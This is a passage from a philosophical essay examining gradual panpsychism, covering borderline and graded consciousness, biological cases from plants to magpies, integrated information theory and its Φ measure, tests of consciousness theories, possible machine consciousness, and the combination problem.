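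A continuous quantity can also start at zero. A car accelerates from rest to 50 kilometres an hour through every speed in between, but that doesn't mean a parked car is moving very slowly. If mind had grown smoothly from nothing, that would satisfy Spät's principle that nature makes no leaps.

James's answer was that if something of a wholly new kind appears, it doesn't matter how little of it there is at first. He compared those who call early consciousness merely "nascent" to a girl in a novel who excuses her illegitimate baby by saying that it was a very small one. A slowly moving car isn't a new kind of thing, because it is still just a car changing its position. But this answer assumes that if particles lack experience, then experience is a wholly new kind of thing, which emergentists and physicalists dispute. So the continuity argument on its own adds little to the argument against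 emergence.

### Does experience have borderline cases?

A more recent version of the argument avoids the paradox of the heap by claiming that experience differs from heaps. There are borderline heaps, collections of grains that are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not. According to several philosophers, there are no borderline experiences. Their reasoning leads to panpsychism in roughly these steps:

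1. It is never a borderline matter whether something has any experience at all.
2. The complex physical properties that might produce experience, such as having enough nerve cells that are sufficiently connected, all have borderline cases.
3. If experience consisted in having such a property, it would have borderline cases too.
4. Therefore experience does not consist in having any complex physical property of this kind.
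5. Basic properties, such as electric charge, have no borderline cases, so experience is probably basic.

Michael Antony argued in 2006 that our concept of consciousness is sharp, meaning it has no borderline cases, and that this is a problem for physicalism. Jonathan Simon defended a similar claim about sharpness in 2017. Goff argued in 2013 that dualists face a similar problem. If vagueness exists only in language, a law of nature linking brains to experience can't be vague. It would have to specify an exact number of particles at which experience begins, and any such number would seem arbitrary. Goff avoids this problem by holding that experience is already present at the fundamental level of matter.

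*Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Michael Tye, explains the appeal of the first step by comparing consciousness to a light, which is definitely on even when it is dim. Tye once held the opposite view, as Schwitzgebel (2021) notes in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness*. In the book he abandons that view and attributes a basic element of consciousness, which he writes "consciousness*", to fundamental particles.

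The comparison with light is less helpful than it looks, because it leaves open whether experience is like a glow or like radiation. As an electric hob cools, its glow fades from orange to dull red, until nobody can say whether it is still glowing. But one could argue that only the word "glow" is vague, since the hob gives off a definite amount of radiation at every moment.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is the best-known defender of borderline experience. His *Borderline Consciousness, When It's Neither Determinately True nor Determinately False* (2023) sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp boundary between conscious and nonconscious systems, or some cases are indeterminate. He thinks anyone who accepts a broadly scientific picture of consciousness should reject the first three. SelfAwarePatterns' *Borderline consciousness?* (2023) illustrates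 the fourth with lancelets, small fish-like animals with hardly any brain. Perhaps dogs are definitely conscious and protons are definitely not, while lancelets are neither definitely conscious nor definitely nonconscious.

Borderline experience is different from confused experience. Someone who wakes in a strange hotel and doesn't know where she is has a confused experience, but she definitely has one. In a borderline case, it would not be quite right to say either that she had a confused experience or that she had none.

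The main objection to borderline cases of consciousness is that they seem inconceivable. When I try to imagine one, I imagine some experience, and so a definite case. Schwitzgebel replies in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) that this demand is paradoxical, because meeting it would require a definite feeling of something that by hypothesis has no definite feeling. His reply is convincing against the appeal to imagination, because we would fail to imagine borderline experiences from the inside whether or not they existed.

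Schwitzgebel relies on a generalization to argue that consciousness has borderline cases. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he observes that nearly every property with a complex physical or functional basis has borderline cases, including baldness and extraversion. He also describes how a borderline case of consciousness might arise. On some theories, information becomes conscious when a system makes it available to many of its processes at once, and a system could make it available to only some of them. A panpsychist will answer that experience has no complex basis, so the generalization doesn't apply to it. Each side's strongest evidence therefore depends on whether experience is basic, which is what they disagree about.

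Physicalists could also accept the first step and reject the second. Water at a given pressure freezes at a definite temperature, and a brain might become conscious at an equally sharp threshold. Or they could agree with Timothy Williamson that even words like "heap" have exact boundaries that we can't know. If so, an exact point at which a developing brain becomes conscious would be no stranger than an exact point at which grains of sand become a heap.

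Giving experience to particles doesn't solve the problem for panpsychists. A fertilized egg presumably has no experience as a whole, even if its particles do, but a grown woman does. An experience belonging to the whole must therefore begin somewhere in between, either sharply or through borderline cases. Teilhard's distinction between true and false unities makes this especially awkward for Spät. It counts a molecule as one thing and a drop of water as a mere collection, so somewhere between the two, matter passes from having no mind as a whole to having one.

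### More conscious, or conscious of more?

Experience could come in degrees even if it had no borderline cases. A door is either shut or open, but an open door can be more or less open. So we have to ask what it would mean for one creature to be more conscious than another.

In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that states of consciousness don't lie on a single scale, even though a patient waking from an anaesthetic seems to become steadily more conscious. The states differ in several ways, including how rich a person's perceptions are and how freely the person can use them to reason and act. Someone having a vivid dream may see rich colours but have hardly any control, while a drowsy driver may see little but still steer. The three also deny that being a subject of experience is a matter of degree. A drowsy driver is conscious of less than an alert one but has a point of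 view just as much.

Andrew Lee replied in 2023 that the usual objections to degrees of consciousness fail. He thinks that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is true, and that most theories imply that it does. On a theory where consciousness consists in something measurable, such as the amount of information a system brings together, more of that thing could be more consciousness.

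Experiments on whether perceptual awareness comes in degrees have produced mixed results. In 2004 Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene showed people words in such quick succession that they often missed one, and asked them to rate its visibility on a continuous scale. Most ratings were near one end or the other, as if people had either seen the word or not. Morten Overgaard and colleagues, using a scale with fewer, carefully described steps, found that people also report glimpses in between. But the participants were conscious throughout, so these experiments can show at most whether awareness of a word comes in degrees.

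Spät's scale from electron to human being seems mostly to measure how much a being is conscious of. A person can tell apart more things than a magpie can, and can think about thinking. It doesn't follow that a person's pain is more intense than a magpie's. If an electron were conscious of only one difference, its experience would be very simple, but it would still definitely be an experience. Calling the electron's mind rudimentary therefore doesn't make panpsychism a more modest claim.

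### Acacias, single cells and magpies

Spät supports his scale with four main cases from biology. In one, more than 3,000 kudu, a kind of antelope, died after South African farmers began fencing them in during the 1980s. The biologist Wouter van Hoven noticed that free-ranging giraffes fed on an acacia for no longer than ten minutes and then moved upwind to another. He concluded that acacias damaged by browsing raise the level of bitter tannins in their leaves and release ethylene gas, which prompts trees downwind to raise theirs too. The fenced kudu could not move away and were poisoned. Spät infers that plants perceive their surroundings and can communicate.

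He relies on a one-page news report from 1990, but the general phenomenon is real. Richard Karban and colleagues pooled 48 studies in 2014 and found that plants generally resist insects and other plant-eaters better if their neighbours have been damaged. In 2023 a Japanese team led by Yuri Aratani filmed the process in thale cress, a small weed. When the plants took in vapours from damaged leaves, calcium levels rose in their cells, starting with those around their breathing pores. The study explains the response as a chain of chemical events, but it doesn't show whether there is anything it is like to be the plant.

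*Paramecium* swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs. When it hits an obstacle, it reverses the beat, turns and tries again, and it also flees from picric acid. Spät calls this a nonconscious directedness at a goal. Physiologists know how the reversal works. Touch lets charged particles through the cell membrane, a brief electrical signal follows, and calcium entering the hairs reverses their beat. A 2023 mathematical model of these steps by Romain Brette and colleagues reproduces the swimming.

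Other single cells are more flexible. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena squirted plastic beads at *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to a surface. The cell typically bent away or reversed the beating of its hairs first, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Whether it contracted again or let go was as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Spät cites a 1974 experiment on bacteria by Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso, who exposed *E. coli* to an attractive and a repellent chemical at the same time. The bacteria moved towards or away from the mixture depending on which chemical was at the more effective concentration. Spät says such bacteria always head promptly for the place with the most sugar, but they can't steer. They swim in a straight line, tumble and set off in a random direction, tumbling less often when conditions have improved over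 the last few seconds.

In 2021 Henry Mattingly and colleagues measured the information *E. coli* uses to choose how to swim, and found it was much less than the one bit the bacterium would need to be sure of swimming the right way. Spät credits an electron with one bit, so if we only counted bits, a bacterium's choice might rank below an electron. His scale therefore can't rest on the amount of information alone.

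Magpies are the most impressive case. In 2008 Helmut Prior, Ariane Schwarz and Onur Güntürkün put coloured stickers on the throats of five magpies, where the birds could see them only in a mirror. At least two of the birds tried to remove the mark when they had a mirror. The birds largely ignored black stickers, which were invisible against their black feathers, so they were probably not reacting to the feel of the sticker. Spät says the study clearly proved that magpies are self-conscious.

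It now looks doubtful that magpies reliably pass the mirror test. Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated the magpie experiment in 2020 and found no evidence of self-recognition. Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported in 2019 that cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, scraped their throats after seeing a mark there in a mirror. Gordon Gallup, who invented the test, doubts that the fish recognize themselves. Even a clear pass shows only that an animal connects the image with its own body. A robot could be programmed to do that, and an animal that fails the test, such as a dog, may still feel pain.

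Spät has better evidence that other mammals feel pain. A wounded cat cries out, avoids whatever hurt it, cleans the wound and responds to anaesthetics, and its brain resembles ours. The response to anaesthetics is weaker evidence than it seems, because a team led by Ken Yokawa found in 2018 that anaesthetics also stop a Venus flytrap from closing. But the other similarities are a good reason to believe that cats suffer, and they become fewer as we move from cats to fish, insects and bacteria.

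None of the cases concerns anything simpler than a living cell. A single *E. coli* contains millions of protein molecules, arranged so that it can sense, remember for a few seconds and move. The biology shows that sensing and responding are much older than brains, but it gives no reason to extend mind from the bacterium to the electron. Spät has only philosophical arguments for that step.

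## Can the degree of mind be measured?

Spät's biological cases stop at the bacterium, but he also found a scientific form of his view, integrated information theory, that seems to apply to even simpler things. Tononi has been developing the theory for more than two decades. In principle, one can use it to calculate a number, Φ (the Greek letter phi), for any physical system, whether a brain, a bacterium or a light sensor. Tononi takes Φ to be the amount of consciousness the system has.

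### Light sensors and cameras

*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) begins by comparing a person with a photodiode. Both face a blank screen that switches on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode beeps or stays silent. The photodiode has only two possible states, so its response carries one bit of information. The person could have seen any frame of any film instead, and each frame would have put her brain in a different state, so when she sees light, she rules out vastly more alternatives than the photodiode.

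A large number of possible states can't be enough for consciousness, because cameras have that too. A chip made of a million photodiodes can be in 2 to the power of a million states. But the photodiodes don't affect one another, and if someone cut the chip into a million separate sensors, each would respond exactly as before. But when surgeons sever the main connection between the two hemispheres of a brain, Tononi argues, the patient ends up with two separate streams of experience. He concludes that a conscious system must have many possible states, and that its parts must depend on one another.

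### How to calculate Φ

Φ is meant to capture both requirements in one number. In the 2004 version, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Put A into all its possible states at random, and measure how much B's response depends on A. The result is the *effective information* from A to B. It equals H(A) + H(B) − H(AB), where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits about the state of A, of B, or of the two together.
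3. Do the same from B to A, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the system in two, and find the division across which the parts affect each other least. The effective information across this weakest link is Φ.

Step 4 needs an adjustment because a single element can share very little information with anything, so the weakest link would nearly always be the division that separates one element from the rest. Tononi therefore ranks divisions by the information the parts share as a proportion of the most the smaller part could hold. He then reports the actual number of bits shared across the lowest-ranked division.

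Suppose a system has two elements, A and B, each either on or off, and each always copies the state the other had a moment before. If we set A by tossing a fair coin, its entropy is 1 bit. B copies A, so its entropy is also 1 bit. Together they have only 1 bit, because the only combinations are on–on and off–off. The effective information from A to B is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It is also 1 bit from B to A, and there is only one way to divide two elements, so Φ = 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

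If the two elements are not connected, setting A by a coin toss does not affect B. Their joint entropy is the sum of their separate entropies, so the effective information is 0 in both directions and Φ = 0. If B copies A but does not affect it, Φ = 1 + 0 = 1 bit.

If two of the copying pairs are unconnected, the four elements as a whole have Φ = 0, because neither pair affects the other, but each pair still has a Φ of 2 bits. Tononi calls each pair a *complex*, a set of elements whose Φ is above zero and which isn't part of a larger set with a higher Φ. He regards complexes as the subjects of experience.

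The smallest set Tononi considers has two elements, so by his definition an electron can't have any Φ. Spät's scale of mind therefore starts lower than Tononi's.

The definition also can't be applied in practice to anything large, because the number of ways to divide a system in two grows too quickly. Ten elements can be divided in 511 ways, and a hundred in about 6 × 10²⁹. Tononi acknowledges that measuring Φ accurately in real brains won't be easy, and he relies on approximations and small computer models.

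### The cortex, the cerebellum and sleep

Tononi's best evidence concerns the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement. He says it has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Yet losing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, while losing the cortex destroys it, so the number of neurons can't be what matters.

The difference may lie in how the neurons are connected. In the cortex, specialized groups of neurons for colour, movement or sound exchange signals over long distances, whereas patches of the cerebellum work largely on their own. When Tononi built a model network from three tightly connected groups with few links between them, it broke up into three complexes, each with a Φ of 20 bits. A network he optimized for Φ reached 74 bits. Its elements all had different patterns of connections, and each could reach all the others.

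Dreamless sleep also fits the theory. Neurons in the cortex fire about as often then as in quiet wakefulness, so a lack of activity can't explain why experience fades. In Tononi's simulations, the sleeping network reacted in much the same way to every disturbance, so it had few distinguishable states. In 2013 Adenauer Casali and colleagues turned a similar idea into a practical test. They applied a magnetic pulse to people's brains, recorded the electrical response and measured how far a computer could compress the recording. Responses from people who were awake were harder to compress than those from people in dreamless sleep or under an anaesthetic. The test is a useful index of consciousness in human patients, but it doesn't measure Φ, and it gives no information about bacteria or photodiodes.

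### The current version

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) present the latest revision of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with features that they believe every experience has, such as being unified and being *for* the one who has it, and then ask what a physical system must be like to account for them. The 2004 measure described a system's capacity regardless of what the system was doing, while the current one applies to its state at a given moment. If several candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest score counts as conscious.

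A conscious system must now both affect itself and be affected by itself, and its score depends on whichever is weaker. If B copies A and A doesn't depend on B, nothing inside the system affects A, so the pair now scores zero instead of the 1 bit it had under the 2004 measure.

This matters for the one-bit photodiode that Spät cites. *Qualia*, a version of the theory from 2009, models a photodiode as a sensor and a detector that copies it. These two binary elements could have been in any of four earlier states, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. If the detector is on now, the sensor must have been on a moment ago. That leaves two possible earlier states, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the device has generated 1 bit of information. But the detector has no effect on the sensor, so under the current rules this photodiode has no consciousness. The "minimally conscious" photodiode in *From the Phenomenology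 to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the 2014 version, needs a second element that stores a record of the light and makes the detector more sensitive to it at the next moment.

Φ is now a sum over all the ways in which parts of the system constrain one another, so it can be very large. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks of only six elements each. One, in which signals mostly run in a single direction, has a Φ of 0.48 "ibits", the unit of the current theory. The other, a lattice with many feedback loops, has a Φ of 11,452. If Φ measures consciousness, rewiring six elements can multiply it more than twenty thousand times, which is hard to reconcile with Spät's idea that mind grows steadily with physical complexity.

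The new version also changes what "physical" means. For Albantakis and colleagues, something is physical if a conscious observer can manipulate it and observe the effects. This resembles Davies's definition, but they take experience to be the one thing whose existence is certain and infer the physical world from it. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0’s Realist Idealism* classifies the result as a kind of idealism. A panpsychist who wants to place mind within an independent nature may not accept all of this.

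### Jam and observers

In 2013 Koch and Tononi replied in The New York Review of Books to John Searle's review of Koch's book about the theory. Searle had objected that consciousness can't be spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam", because there must be a point where one person's consciousness ends and another's begins. They answered that only local peaks of integrated information are conscious, so each American has one consciousness, with none in between and none belonging to the United States as a whole.

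This is a good answer to the jam objection, but the theory is still friendly to panpsychism. Searle pointed out that Koch's book had called it "an elaborate version of panpsychism" and described even the air as conscious. The two statements are compatible if tiny subjects exist nearly everywhere, so that the molecules in the air have minds although the air does not. This is close to Spät's view of stones and their particles, but he concluded that *all* of physical reality has mental properties, whereas Tononi's theory excludes anything with a Φ of zero.

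The copying elements support Koch and Tononi's reply to Searle's other complaint, that information depends on an observer, because whether B changes when A does not depend on interpretation. The choice of elements is less clear-cut, since we can describe a brain as a network of single neurons, small groups of neurons or whole regions, and each description gives a different Φ. Tononi uses the scale at which Φ is highest. This rule removes the observer's choice, but it is a stipulation that nobody has tested independently.

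Searle asked why a system that has Φ should feel anything, even if Φ were perfectly objective. Tononi answers that experience *is* integrated information. Many physicalists make the same kind of claim when they say that pain is a process in the nerves, and Spät's argument by elimination depends on rejecting such identities. If Spät accepts Tononi's identity, he seems to give up one of his own premises. If he doesn't, Φ is only something that accompanies mind in human beings, and he needs another reason to think that it also accompanies mind in photodiodes.

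### Conscious grids

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Φ gives absurd results, because some very simple circuits, such as those that correct errors in data, would have a higher Φ than a human brain if they were large enough. Tononi accepted that such circuits would have a high Φ and added an even simpler example. On his theory, a flat square grid of identical logic gates is conscious, even if it does nothing that anyone would call intelligent.

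A grid's Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, because cutting the grid down the middle severs one connection in each row. A grid of a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000. Cutting a single line of gates in two severs only one connection, so the line's Φ stays tiny however long it is.

Tononi replied that science often overturns common sense, as when people learned that the Earth moves around the Sun. Aaronson answered with the example of a thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. Nobody would accept its reading as a discovery about heat, because part of what we mean by "heat" is what boiling water has more of than ice. Similarly, we fix what we mean by "conscious" through clear cases, and a measure that ranks a grid of gates above a person gets one of them wrong.

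Tononi also appealed to the theory's success with the cerebellum. Aaronson asked how anyone knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious. Patients who lose it report that their experience continues, but perhaps the cerebellum had a separate experience that they never shared. If common sense can rule out that possibility, it can also rule out the conscious grid. Tononi's own model makes the problem worse, since each patch of the cerebellum is a small complex and should have a little consciousness of its own.

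It is less clear how much this damages panpsychism, since someone who believes that electrons have experiences can hardly call a conscious grid absurd. But Spät's view, like Teilhard's law, requires mind to increase with organized complexity, and a grid is about as uniform as a physical system can be. If Tononi is right about grids, Φ does not always increase with organized complexity, so it does not measure mind on Spät's scale.

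### The 2025 test

The best-known test of the theory set it against global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. Baars compares the mind to a theatre. Many specialized processes work in the dark, and information becomes conscious when it reaches a small lit stage where they can all use it.

Supporters of both theories worked with a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, and agreed in advance on the predictions and how to interpret the results. They published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while the researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with magnetic sensors outside the head or, in some patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

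Tononi's side predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would respond, and stay synchronized with one another, for as long as the picture was visible. The responses lasted that long, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronization. Supporters of the workspace theory predicted bursts of activity in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, when the picture appeared and when it vanished. The second burst was generally missing, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features of what people saw.

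Both theories therefore failed on an important point. Integrated information theory's failure counts more against Tononi's account of where and how the brain integrates information than against Φ itself, which the consortium did not calculate. In a 2023 open letter, more than a hundred researchers had already called the theory pseudoscience, partly because of its implications for simple grids. That label seems too harsh for a theory whose supporters agreed to a test, part of which it failed, but it is fairer for the theory's claims about grids and photodiodes, which the test didn't address.

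No experiment of this kind could test the theory's claims about simple systems such as photodiodes. A rival theory could hold that a system has experience only if its Φ exceeds some threshold well below that of any waking human brain. It would fit every result from waking people as well as Tononi's theory does, but it would imply that photodiodes feel nothing. A panpsychist can argue that a theory without a threshold is simpler. That may be a good argument, but it is a philosophical one that doesn't depend on brain scans.

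In *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, Love (2026) concludes more generally that science can't settle whether something has experience. Researchers can study which brain activity accompanies the experiences people report, but if the theory implied that a power grid was conscious, nobody could check. Even reports can mislead. Tononi holds that if electrodes made every neuron in a brain fire exactly as yours do, while the connections between the neurons were blocked, that brain would be unconscious. If the nerves to its muscles still worked, its owner would say everything you say, including "I am conscious."

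Physicists can measure temperatures inside stars, where nobody can place a thermometer, because they can test their theories of stars in other ways, for example against the light that stars give off. No comparable test could show whether a photodiode has a tiny experience, because it would behave in exactly the same way with or without one.

### Machines

Barthelmeß and colleagues use gradual panpsychism to argue that Hyper, a program that proves theorems in formal logic, can count as conscious. They gave it the sentence "The dog chewed on a bone", translated into logic, together with relevant facts from a database of almost three million. Hyper drew conclusions for up to 30 seconds. The system then sorted the terms in these conclusions into clusters by meaning, picked one cluster and repeated the process from there. It moved from the dog to animals, gardening, lawns, the weather and finally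 water. With other settings it ended up at clothing. Barthelmeß and colleagues call this mind wandering, but they had programmed the system to drop the terms it had just used and to choose a cluster of moderate similarity. It was therefore bound to drift, and the drift is no evidence that it experiences anything.

Barthelmeß and colleagues match Hyper's parts to Baars's theatre, with the line of reasoning it is currently extending as the stage. They also treat global workspace theory as a special case of Tononi's, which seems to be a mistake. In the workspace theory, consciousness depends on how a system shares information. An electron or a stone has no workspace, so the theory gives no support to panpsychism, though a panpsychist could accept it as an account of how matter must be organized to have a mind like ours. Tononi's theory concerns the physical connections in the machine. Chandaria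 and colleagues describe a four-element network with a Φ of about 391 ibits and a 117-element computer that simulates it perfectly but has a Φ below 6. Barthelmeß and colleagues suggest that Tononi's method could in theory determine how conscious Hyper is, but they did not try it. On an ordinary computer, Hyper would probably count as hardly conscious at all.

Chandaria and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose a framework for judging whether AI systems are conscious. They set aside panpsychism and most other metaphysical views. Even if particles have experiences, they argue, panpsychists still have to find out which kinds of organization produce a mind with experiences of its own, just as physicalists do. The framework combines evidence about a system with degrees of confidence in different theories to estimate the probability that the system is conscious. For current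 language models, the estimate ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions.

This is a sensible way to treat panpsychists who attribute experience only to particles, but it is less neutral towards Spät. The framework covers any experience with content, however simple, and Chandaria and colleagues regard it as uncontroversial that a thermostat scores 0.00. But a thermostat detects whether a room is too cold and responds accordingly, which is enough for a mind in Spät's sense. In the current version of Tononi's theory, even a light sensor with a little feedback has some experience.

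## How could many small minds make one large one?

Even if every particle in the cook's brain has a tiny experience, it doesn't follow that the cook has one. Her brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, but one person feels a single pain. The question of how so many small experiences could make up hers is the combination problem, which William Seager named in 1995. In 2026 Chandaria and colleagues still described it as the central difficulty for panpsychists who build human experience out of the experiences of particles.

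### A hundred feelings

William James gave the problem its best-known form in 1890, while attacking the theory that minds consist of "mind-dust". He imagined packing a hundred feelings together as closely as possible. Each, he wrote, remains "the same feeling it always was", with no access to the others. If a consciousness of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a totally new fact. A curious law of nature might create it whenever the hundred came together, but nobody could deduce it from them. James also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However closely they stand and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

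James thought more generally that a sum exists only for a bystander who sees its parts together. He held that water is just the old atoms in a new position, and that its "new properties" are their combined effects on other things, such as our senses. Few philosophers accept this about water, since a molecule presumably exists whether or not anyone observes it. The idea still explains why experience is a special case. Dots on a screen can make up a face for the people watching, but the cook's pain can't exist only for a bystander, because she feels it herself.

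### Subjects, qualities and structure

In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers divides the problem into three. James raised the one about subjects: how could many subjects, each with its own point of view, make up another subject?

The second problem concerns qualities. Physicists need only a few basic properties, such as mass and charge, to describe matter. If each of these is in itself a form of experience, as Russellian panpsychists believe, a few basic qualities have to make up every colour, smell and pain. A television screen produces nearly all its colours from three kinds of dot, but this does not explain how qualities could combine, because the dots stay red, green and blue, and yellow appears only to someone whose eyes and brain respond to them together. Panpsychists could instead give particles the full range of qualities, including the smell of coffee. Chalmers objects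 that most of these qualities would then have no effects, unless physics is much more complicated than it seems.

The third concerns structure. The cook sees a round pan to the left of a kettle, but her brain is a folded mass of cells that need not contain anything round corresponding to the pan. If an electron's experience is what its charge is in itself, the experiences should have the same arrangement as the charges. Combining them should then produce something with the structure of brain tissue rather than of the scene she sees. Chalmers regards this as one of the more powerful arguments against Russellian panpsychism. He thinks the best answer is that experience follows the pattern of information in the brain, since nerve cells can represent a round pan without forming a circle. But in physical terms, such patterns are a rather arbitrary selection from everything that goes on in a brain,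 so panpsychists have to explain why experiences should combine along these lines.

### How the gap returns

Goff turned James's point about subjects into an argument in 2009. In Chalmers's version, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If small subjects make up the cook's mind, their existence, experiences and physical arrangement together make her mind unavoidable.
2. We can conceive of all those subjects existing, with the same experiences and arrangement, and no further subject.
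3. What we can conceive in this way is possible.
4. Therefore small subjects do not make up the cook's mind.

Step 2 relies on beings like those Carruthers and Schechter imagined, which Chalmers calls panpsychist zombies. Many physicalists answer the ordinary zombie argument by rejecting its version of step 3, but panpsychists who used that step to argue against physicalism can't easily reject it here.

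Spät has a similar problem, though he didn't argue from zombies. James's hundred-and-first feeling fits Broad's definition of strong emergence. If the cook's pain is related to her particles as that feeling is to the first hundred, it too is strongly emergent, which Spät's fourth premise is supposed to rule out.

The gap between small and large experiences may be narrower than the one between matter and mind, as Goff says, but Sam Coleman argues in *Combination for Panpsychists* that it still undermines panpsychism. If panpsychism appeals because it makes the origin of minds intelligible, it loses that appeal when a step on the way to our own minds is left unexplained. This seems right about panpsychism as an explanation, but it affects the argument from simplicity less, since a view can be simpler than its rivals and still leave something unexplained.

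Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, replies that other theorists face similar questions. The cook sees the pan, hears it sizzle and feels the burn in one unified experience, and nobody can fully explain how these elements come together. Perhaps we are all missing some key facts about how mental things combine. The comparison helps panpsychists more with qualities and structure than with subjects, because the sight and the sound already belong to the same person, whereas the electrons' experiences supposedly belong to different subjects.

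### What makes a unity?

Spät's view at least limits how many large minds there are. Following Teilhard, he distinguishes heaps from true unities. In *Gradueller Panpsychismus*, he says we can cut a diamond into pieces but can't divide an atom without destroying what makes it that atom. He also quotes the sixteenth-century philosopher Giordano Bruno, who held that a table as such has no soul, although every part of it contains some spiritual substance. The carpenter, unlike the table, has a mind as a whole because her cells form an organized unity.

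This test for minds is too generous in some cases and unclear in others. A mechanical clock stops when someone removes its mainspring, so it seems to be as much a unity as a cell. Some flatworms survive being cut in two, and each half grows into a complete worm. More basically, close physical organization doesn't explain why many experiences should become one. Spät says that a sufficiently complex body "bundles" the mental properties of matter, but the bundling is what needs explaining. He also describes a unity as more than the sum of its parts, but he hasn't said how the parts would explain the extra element, and if they don't, it is strongly emergent.

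Integrated information theory has a more exact rule, that among overlapping systems only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Cermeño Aínsa (2025), in *Evaluating Panpsychism*, expects a successful panpsychism to be compatible with this theory and to give some indication of how to solve the combination problem. The theory helps by avoiding combination. When neurons join a system with a higher Φ, they lose any minds of their own, so the cook's mind replaces those minds instead of being made of them.

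The rule also makes consciousness depend on a system's surroundings, as Chalmers points out. Suppose engineers linked a group of people so closely that the group had a higher Φ than any member. Each person would stop being a subject, even if nothing in their own brain had changed. Most people would see this as a reason to doubt the rule.

### Bonds between subjects

Panpsychists who want small minds to survive inside large ones need something that joins them. Goff has proposed that a relation, *phenomenal bonding*, can join subjects to form a further subject. Physicists describe how things are related in space without saying what spatial relations are in themselves, so phenomenal bonding could be their hidden nature. One candidate for the bond is the relation between the cook's sight of the pan and her pain, which she experiences together.

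Chalmers considers bonding one of the more promising ideas, but it has trouble producing subjects of the right size. Suppose that whenever A bonds with B and B with C, A also bonds with C. If bonds are spatial relations, all the particles in the universe would then make up one giant subject, because everything in space is spatially related to everything else. If bonds don't carry over in this way, every bonded pair might be a separate subject, leaving countless tiny subjects but none the size of a person.

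A similar question arises in the relational interpretation of quantum mechanics, where physical facts hold only relative to an observer and even a particle can count as an observer. *The Combination Problem for Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2024) argues that a collection of tiny observers doesn't automatically form a large one, and that something more is needed, perhaps a relation between them. It also mentions the "universalist" answer that *any* collection of subjects forms a new subject.

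Universalism removes the need for a special bond but produces far too many minds. The cook's brain would be a subject, and so would her brain minus one atom, presumably with almost the same pain. A particle in her brain and another on the moon would also form a subject. It may help to accept, with Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, that the number of subjects needn't always be a definite whole number, but this doesn't explain how one subject arises from others. *Combination and Confusion* (Schreick 2025) nonetheless defends literal combination, the view that small subjects make up large ones.

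### A new subject

Emergent panpsychists accept James's conclusion that small minds do not combine into a large one. They propose that when particles come together in the right way, a law of nature produces a new subject in addition to the small ones. But this large subject is then as basic as a soul and faces the same exclusion problem. The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg proposes that large subjects slightly influence their parts, which should in principle show up as a departure from the known laws of physics.

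Voigt, in *Menschliche Personalität als Problem des Panpsychismus* ("Human Personhood as a Problem for Panpsychism"), reports that defenders justify this step by distinguishing "strong" emergence, in which subjects give rise to a new subject, from "superstrong" emergence, in which something of a different category appears. They find only the second objectionable. Spät could use this distinction to allow large minds to emerge while denying that mind emerges from mindless matter. But nobody could deduce the new subject from the old ones, and he objected to strong emergence because it leaves such things a mystery.

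Voigt nevertheless thinks that emergent panpsychism suits human beings better than its panpsychist rivals, because people are responsible for their beliefs and actions. Those beliefs and actions must therefore be their own, not merely the activity of many small subjects or part of a larger subject's activity. This is a reason to want large subjects to be independent, but we can't use it to work out which arrangements of particles produce them.

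### One cosmic mind

Cosmopsychists begin with a single consciousness belonging to the whole universe, from which our minds would derive. Nagasawa and Wager, in *Panpsychism and Priority Cosmopsychism*, compare this with the idea that a circle is more basic than its two halves. A heap depends on its grains, but we get semicircles by dividing a circle. Teilhard left room for such a view. In a passage that Spät quotes, he calls the universe a kind of gigantic "atom", the only thing that is truly indivisible.

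Nagasawa and Wager claim a second advantage. Every particle might consist of smaller ones, without end. There would then be no smallest things to have basic experience, as some panpsychists think they do, but the cosmos could still have it.

But if one mind comes first, it has to divide into many. The cook is in pain and her neighbour isn't, and neither has access to the other's experience or to the cosmic one. James's example works just as well in reverse, since it is hard to see how one person thinking of a twelve-word sentence could give rise to twelve people who each know only one word. Goff once described individual minds as abstractions from the cosmic mind, which Voigt thought named the problem more than it solved it. According to Voigt, Goff has since given this up in favour of the idea that individual minds "inherit" their subjectivity.

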